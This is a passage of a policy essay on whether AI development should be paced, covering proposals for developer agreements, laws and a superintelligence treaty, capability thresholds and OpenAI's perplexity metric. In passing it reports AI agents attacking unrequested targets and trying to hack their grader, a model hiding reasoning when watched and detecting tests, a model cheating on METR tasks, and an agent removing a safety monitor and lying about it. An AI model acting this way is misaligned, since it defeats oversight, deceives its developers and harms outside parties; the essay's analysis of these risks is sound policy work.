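So Sacks's charge doesn't fit the rules Anthropic has proposed very well, but it is more plausible as a prediction of their later effects. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with more than 10^25 operations, and a fast-growing startup could earn $500 million while still far behind the frontier. Whether the rules eventually protect incumbents depends largely on whether Congress keeps both thresholds and raises them as the industry grows.

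### Concentrated power and weaker defences

Sacks also wrote in August that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

Mark Zuckerberg argued for releasing models openly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024. He wrote that if developers kept every model closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries, who are good at stealing models, would have the best ones, while universities and small businesses would miss out. If everyone had similar models, he argued, large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off attackers.

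In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were scaring the public with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open models.

Withholding a model leaves some defenders worse off. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so a small hospital outside the programme could not use it to look for security flaws in its own systems.

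Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, worries more about government power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 makes this fear realistic.

But the department acted without the kind of law Le Pogam opposes. *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two free-market commentators, objected to the order as an escalation of government intervention, whatever people thought of Anthropic's lobbying. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico story in which AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown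 worse than anything Biden had proposed. So the absence of a law doesn't guarantee that developers will be free to decide.

A law could also restrain officials. Anthropic wants the Commerce Department to have to ask a federal court before blocking a model, and to support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained this in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

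The best reply to Zuckerberg is that defenders benefit most when they get a dangerous capability before attackers do, and open weights give it to both on the same day. In early December, US agencies and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. This followed speculation that AI models had made mathematical discoveries that could compromise some existing encryption, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that some unexpected capabilities could be terrifying, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. While these companies have that lead, they can warn everyone else before a dangerous capability spreads.

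Zuckerberg has become more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Amodei wants rules that allow open weights while addressing their particular risks. He adds that open weights only partly spread power, because people still need a lot of compute to run the strongest models.

Much depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw faster than attackers can exploit it. If a hospital takes six months to update its software, publishing a model that finds flaws in an hour will mostly help attackers. Wide access looks much better if AI can also write and install the repair within the hour.

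### The race with China

Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, InfoCom reported. He answered Amodei's call for a slowdown in September by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The administration opposes slowing the industry as a whole, but it has restricted one model and asked to test others, so it does not leave every release to the developer. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement and would not adopt the constraints that American developers accepted.

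Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. His examples show that a country can regulate a technology and still compete in it, but not that it could safely slow the technology's development, because the United States kept developing better nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War.

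Amodei shares Trump's concern about China but draws a different conclusion. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American developers have a bigger lead and can be more careful.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the lead is far too short for that plan (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, 2026). He expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

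Trump's argument holds only if whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If Lifland is right about how long it will take to make AI safe, the winner of a fast race might not control it. The dispute therefore depends on whether the American lead is longer than the time needed to make the next models safe.

### Profiting from the alarm

Amodei published his second essay on pacing eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which was the largest in history according to Denar.mk, citing Bloomberg. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion and treated the essay as self-interested. It argued that Amodei did not want to stop AI, only to regulate it through organisations with ties to Anthropic's founders and investors. It also reproduced a parody of his announcement, titled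 "We Must Regulate My Competition".

Townhall's columnist had made a similar argument before the listing. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had never turned an annual profit, and that regulation that kept out competitors would be "the cheapest advantage available." Sacks disputes that METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or government-licensed testers would run the mandatory tests, so officials could refuse a licence to anyone with such ties.

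Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it, though Alberto also mentions the theory that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of the listing. Anthropic also gave up an early commercial opportunity. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it did not want to start a race.

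Other evidence is less flattering to Anthropic. In one case, the company played down the danger when its own model was to blame. After Claude hacked outside organisations, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." It later walked the letter back, according to thezvi. The latest essay may also cost Anthropic little. EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected it to have little near-term effect on the company's revenue or computing costs.

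A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, has money at stake too. Whether people outside the companies find the same dangers is a more useful test. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the July break-in, though Sacks told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The warnings about recursive self-improvement have less outside support because they depend mostly on the developers' internal data, which METR has only recently begun to examine at Anthropic.

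## The case for shared limits, by agreement, law or treaty

Supporters of shared limits accept Sacks's point that a worried developer can hold back its own model, but they object that its competitors can carry on. Some want developers to slow down together, and others want governments to have the power to stop a model's release or training. A third group wants a treaty against developing superintelligence, a loose term for AI far more capable than people. The groups overlap. Amodei, for example, has argued for both joint pacing and new laws.

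### The argument they share

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July fitted most of the common argument into two paragraphs. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. AI models may soon do most of the work of developing new models, and their capabilities could then grow much faster.
2. People don't yet know how to understand or control models that capable, and a failure could be catastrophic.
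3. With more time, people could reduce this danger.
4. No developer or country will slow down enough by itself, because its rivals would overtake it.
5. Therefore a limit has to apply to all of them at once.

AI already does much of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Research isn't necessarily going eight times as fast, since much of the extra code may serve experiments that lead nowhere. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. But they consider it less clear how much automation would speed up the growth of AI's capabilities or create severe risks.

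Amodei's case for the danger of losing control relies heavily on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's investigation supports his description of the agents' behaviour, but the forecast is his own judgement.

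Developers might also fail to notice such faults before a release. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

Extra time helps only if people can use it to make models safer. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's September pause is small-scale evidence for this view, since staff found real faults in 11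 days and fixed them. But a faulty network configuration is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to deceive its developers, and nobody knows how long it would take to fix that tendency.

Competition makes developers reluctant to take that time alone. Rodriguez notes that every week a developer holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Developers also can't see how careful their rivals are. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it increasingly has to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

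If these premises are true, a limit on everyone would protect people better than one developer's restraint, and the most careful developer would not bear the burden alone. The limit might still do more harm than good, because slower development would delay new medicines and governments could run the system badly. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry about creating a regulator that concentrates power in a few companies. They therefore recommend building tools for pacing now, which would help even if nobody slows down.

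### Developers that slow down together

That is close to what the employees asked for. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause." They want the option to pause, with a third party to support it when the time comes. Experts told Nolan that the companies hope for neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every developer to the same rules at the same time.

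Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weaker evidence that they agree on a remedy, because the request was mild enough for people with quite different plans to sign.

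Anthropic had made a more definite proposal on 4 June. Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They loosely modelled the proposal on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Scientific American reported. All the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Anthropic said it expected to pause if the others verifiably did.

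This conditional commitment is weak because Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise. Such commitments can still help when two developers are each willing to pause if the other does. An inspector they both trust can set a common starting date, so that neither has to go first. The arrangement breaks down if a third developer at the frontier refuses, since the other two never agreed to pause without it.

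Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone a training run is some evidence against his view, but it is far from the coordinated pause that Favaro and Clark described.

In September Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

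- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify what it does.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

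The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that developers would need help from government, including a waiver from antitrust law, and that Amodei envisages four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. Amodei doesn't want developers to wait for legislation. He wrote that they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

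Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares at the time. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so Anthropic could profit from the agreement even if Amodei proposed it sincerely. Embedded evaluators would only partly address Karpf's concerns, because they could catch a developer breaking the agreed limit, but the developers would still decide how strict the limit was.

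In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for capping AI's capability relative to people, on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Suppose a model honestly recommends a new design for a country's power grid, and no engineer can follow the reasoning. Officials would have to accept or reject the design without understanding the case for it. Limiting how far the model's capability exceeds the engineers' might help the officials in a way that making the model more honest would not.

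They also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

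The essay leaves out most of the terms an agreement would need. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit. They give governments no specific role. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

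### Governments that can block a model

The laws of the European Union, California and New York do not set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer may not release a model. The EU comes closest, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, where necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But it has to judge each model separately, because the AI Act does not say in advance which capabilities are too dangerous.

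California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

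Laws like SB 53 depend on developers' good faith. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The United States has no federal law for this purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls when it acted against Fable 5 in June.

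Amodei wants Congress to go much further. His second essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in some detail:

- Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they sell it, and also when they begin to train it or use it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, test and audit the models. The government can stop a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, as long as it follows a defined procedure.
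- Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
- A model that reaches a certain level of capability has to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it doesn't, the government can stop its training or deployment.

The last principle comes closest to a shared limit because it would impose the same requirements on every company whose models reach a given capability level, although someone would have to define the levels. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

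The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. If a developer finished training a much better model on 1 March, it could not use that model to improve its successor until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or 30 May under a 90-day rule. In the meantime, it could keep building the successor with its older models, and its researchers would have time to study how the new model behaves. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

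Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait itself. In this example, it would end on 15 March. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for security and safety research if it finds the model safe to use internally.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout that period, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company continues its other research during it. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too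 low.

All of these estimates are highly uncertain. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a developer might avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades. Postponing pretraining may also be more useful than Lifland's figure suggests, because Anthropic intends to use the time to protect its weights and improve alignment.

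Critics of the proposal mostly consider it too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waits were too short and would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that developers would continue as before, but with official approval.

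Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because officials could apply the limit without having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. He still wants the government to be able to block models. He expects disputes over which models to block, but thinks even disputed decisions would be better than trusting companies to weigh public safety against their own interests.

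Fist and colleagues propose a gentler response than a ban. The government would define thresholds for when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a developer passed one, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. This would interfere less with useful work than a ban, but a developer that expected to win the race might decline the incentives.

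Others doubt that Anthropic would support the law its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called Amodei's essay very good but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, from October, would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei has since promised that passing as much of his five principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

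Trump, who opposes binding rules, could also veto such a bill. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto, though, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need at least 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the party. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many votes without weakening the rules, and sees more promise in narrower measures that both parties already like, such as requiring developers to protect their weights from theft.

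### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories ranged politically from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

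The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's AI for safe purposes.

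Scher and colleagues have good reason to restrict research as well as computing power, because better algorithms would weaken a fixed computing limit every year. If they made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and still train a model that would originally have required nine times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that improves the algorithms, but some of the research they banned would probably have had harmless uses too.

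Supporters of a ban think pacing is too weak because it would delay superintelligent AI without preventing it. Miotti, who leads the pro-ban nonprofit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand." If nobody can control superintelligent AI, losing control of it in 2032 is no safer than losing control of it in 2029. Amodei would answer that researchers could use those three years to learn how to control it. This part of the dispute is therefore about how hard the technical problem is and how long it would take to solve.

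Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that research into controlling AI is falling far behind the growth of its capabilities, and that no technical solution is in sight. It also argues that pre-release tests and export controls are inadequate because they are designed for tools that people might misuse, whereas a superintelligent system could pursue its own objectives. Pre-release tests also happen after the model has been built, which may be too late if it can escape.

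Some legislators want to start with national laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban.

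These proposals differ in what they would ban. Miotti describes superintelligence as autonomous AI that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control, so a very capable model that people could control might be legal under his definition. Sanders and Casar would ban any model that surpasses human abilities, even if people could control it. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by restricting training and research, so inspectors would not have to wait until a model was built to judge what kind it was.

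Amodei has three objections to a pause, which also apply to a ban. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely.

His objection about authoritarian states is strong against a pause that China ignores but weak against a treaty that China joins and keeps. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. thezvi also sees no explanation of why Anthropic would realise in time if it could not build AI safely. Among those who want a ban, Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement.

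AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when AI above a specified level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. If a government kept postponing that development because developers could not show that their models were safe, the slowdown would in practice resemble the ban in the 2025 statement. The essay suggests starting with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first.

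### What triggers a limit, what lifts it and who decides

| Position | What triggers the limit | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among developers | A model reaches a shared capability threshold, or AI research accelerates too much | Developers show that their safeguards are sufficient | Mainly the developers, with outside evaluators in Amodei's version |
| Law | A developer trains a much more capable model, or a model fails a required test or standard | The waiting period ends, or the model meets the standard | A government agency |
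| Treaty | Training or research could lead towards superintelligence | In the 2025 statement, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Governments, with the United States and China leading in the draft treaty |

Suppose a developer trains a model that can do nearly all the work of the developer's own researchers. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the developer would check whether the model had reached the shared threshold. If it had, the developer would show that people could still monitor the model before going further. Under Amodei's law, the developer would have assessed the risks before training began, and an agency or licensed tester would examine the model. The developer would then wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to build a successor, and the agency could extend the wait or block the model. Under the draft treaty, the developer would probably have broken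 the law by training the model.

The conditions for lifting a limit differ just as much. Developers have a commercial interest in finding their own safeguards sufficient. A government agency has less reason to approve a model too early, but Westover and Sheffield doubt that it could judge the danger. Requiring scientific consensus makes early approval much less likely, but a minority of unconvinced scientists might keep the ban in place long after the danger had passed. The 2025 statement does not define how broad the consensus must be.

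It does make public support a formal condition, which neither Amodei nor OpenAI proposes. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would make that decision or get developers to accept it.

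## Can developers measure danger on a common scale?

An agreement, law or treaty can hold every developer to the same limit only if people can tell when a model has reached it. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so two companies could get the same test results for a model and disagree about whether it had crossed one.

### Three sets of thresholds

In short form, these are the main thresholds in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025:

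| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it. CB-2: can replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team developing a new one | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
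| Cyberattacks | No formal threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. Critical: does this against many well-protected critical systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or AI progress has doubled in pace | High: has the effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on AI at about the same cost |

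Automated research is the clearest example of how developers could rate the same model differently. Suppose a company gives each of its 1,000 researchers a copy of a model that writes and debugs experiments as well as a good engineer with ten years' experience, but cannot tell which experiments are worth running. Under OpenAI's framework, this model would be High. Because the company would still need its researchers, the model would not reach Anthropic's threshold unless the pace of AI progress had also doubled.

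The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ between developers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that a High rating in self-improvement triggers security controls at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a model that crosses the automated research threshold can activate the company's conditional promises to delay.

Even where their wording is similar, the companies may use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets in biology against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for expert teams uses the best models of 2023. Advice that a chatbot could already give in 2023 therefore counts as new help under OpenAI's threshold but not under Anthropic's.

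GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, although the company held back Mythos Preview because of concerns about hacking. An agreement therefore could not simply combine the companies' existing rules.

Developers can also require different amounts of proof. Based on test results and experts' assessments, OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model. A developer that acts at that point will restrict a model sooner than one that waits for testers to demonstrate the capability, even if both use the same threshold. Laws have not removed these differences, since the rules in California, New York and the EU build on the companies' own frameworks, as GovAI points out.

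Governments could instead set limits on risk, such as how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) describes such limits as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. It recommends using them to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

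Estimates of the risk of rare disasters are hard to check. Suppose one team estimates that a model raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.11%, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. A second team puts the new chance at 0.2%, which adds 1,000. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to show which team is right, so even if developers agreed on a limit of 500 expected deaths, they would still disagree about whether the model exceeded it.

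### Fragile tests

Even if developers agreed on the wording, the tests could give very different results. METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of how much a model can do on its own. It measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and its time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts. The estimate is 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment, 71 hours under another, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. If developers had agreed to stop at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would have been well within the limit under the strictest treatment and well over it under the other two.

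Neither extreme is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding the loophole may take the kind of skill that makes a model dangerous. Counting every such attempt as a failure would hide that skill.

Many biology tests measure what a model knows, but the danger depends on what a person can do in a laboratory with its help. Researchers tested this directly in a randomized trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Of the participants with access to the models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

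If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people against five. The trial is decent evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit that would still matter if thousands of people tried. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Laboratory trials take months, so developers will often have released a better model before the results arrive.

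When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. A model may do too well on quick tests for anyone to call it safe, while slower, more realistic tests leave it unclear how dangerous the model is.

Models that recognise tests make the results even harder to interpret. A model might break its instructions in 10% of real tasks but never when it notices a test. If it notices half the tests, evaluators will see violations in 5% of them. If the next version behaves just as badly in real tasks but notices 90% of tests, evaluators will see violations in only 1%, and the developer may report a fivefold improvement.

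### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this problem to get worse. In September he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed perplexity as a measure on which developers could base common limits. Altman endorsed the proposal the same day, and eight days later he and Brockman included perplexity in their own.

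Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%.

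Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of these losses over a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity is the exponential of this average (Lambert, *Perplexity of a probability distribution*). Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI calculates its figures on data from its own code. It keeps this data out of training so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. Each percentage below is a score converted into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

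| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 44% | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An upgraded model | Answers to open mathematics problems |
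| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Future models | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

These small steps compound over a text. Across 100 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines of code, a model at 0.76 assigns the actual text more than three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single internal Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could advance in the same way, with many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027," but he doubts that safety research would keep up.

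He prefers perplexity to ordinary tests because he thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, draw them out. Ordinary tests also go out of date. GPT-2 would fail nearly everything on a modern test, and GPT-4 came close to full marks on many of the tests used for GPT-2. Developers can measure perplexity for both models.

Research from outside OpenAI gives this some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But all the models had the same training data, way of dividing text into tokens and basic design, none of which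 competing developers share.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit that they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone." His example of such a milestone is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which have obvious gaps. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

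If the first limit were 0.70, a developer whose model was approaching that score would stop pretraining it until the new kind of monitor existed. Once developers met that condition, they would agree on a lower limit with a new condition. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. He also didn't specify how to measure whether a condition had been met or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without a definition of the new monitor, a developer in a hurry could call almost any improved monitor a successor.

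Choosing the limit would be just as hard. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a point to pause and assess the risks before models became more capable, not the score at which they were known to become dangerous. Dangerous abilities might already have appeared at 0.74, or might not appear until 0.60.

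### Why two developers' scores don't match

The most immediate practical problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently, so two models that predict a passage equally well can have different average losses per token. For example, if developer A's system divides a passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.8, the total loss is 250 × 0.8 = 200. If developer B's system divides the same passage into 200 tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.0, the total is also 200.

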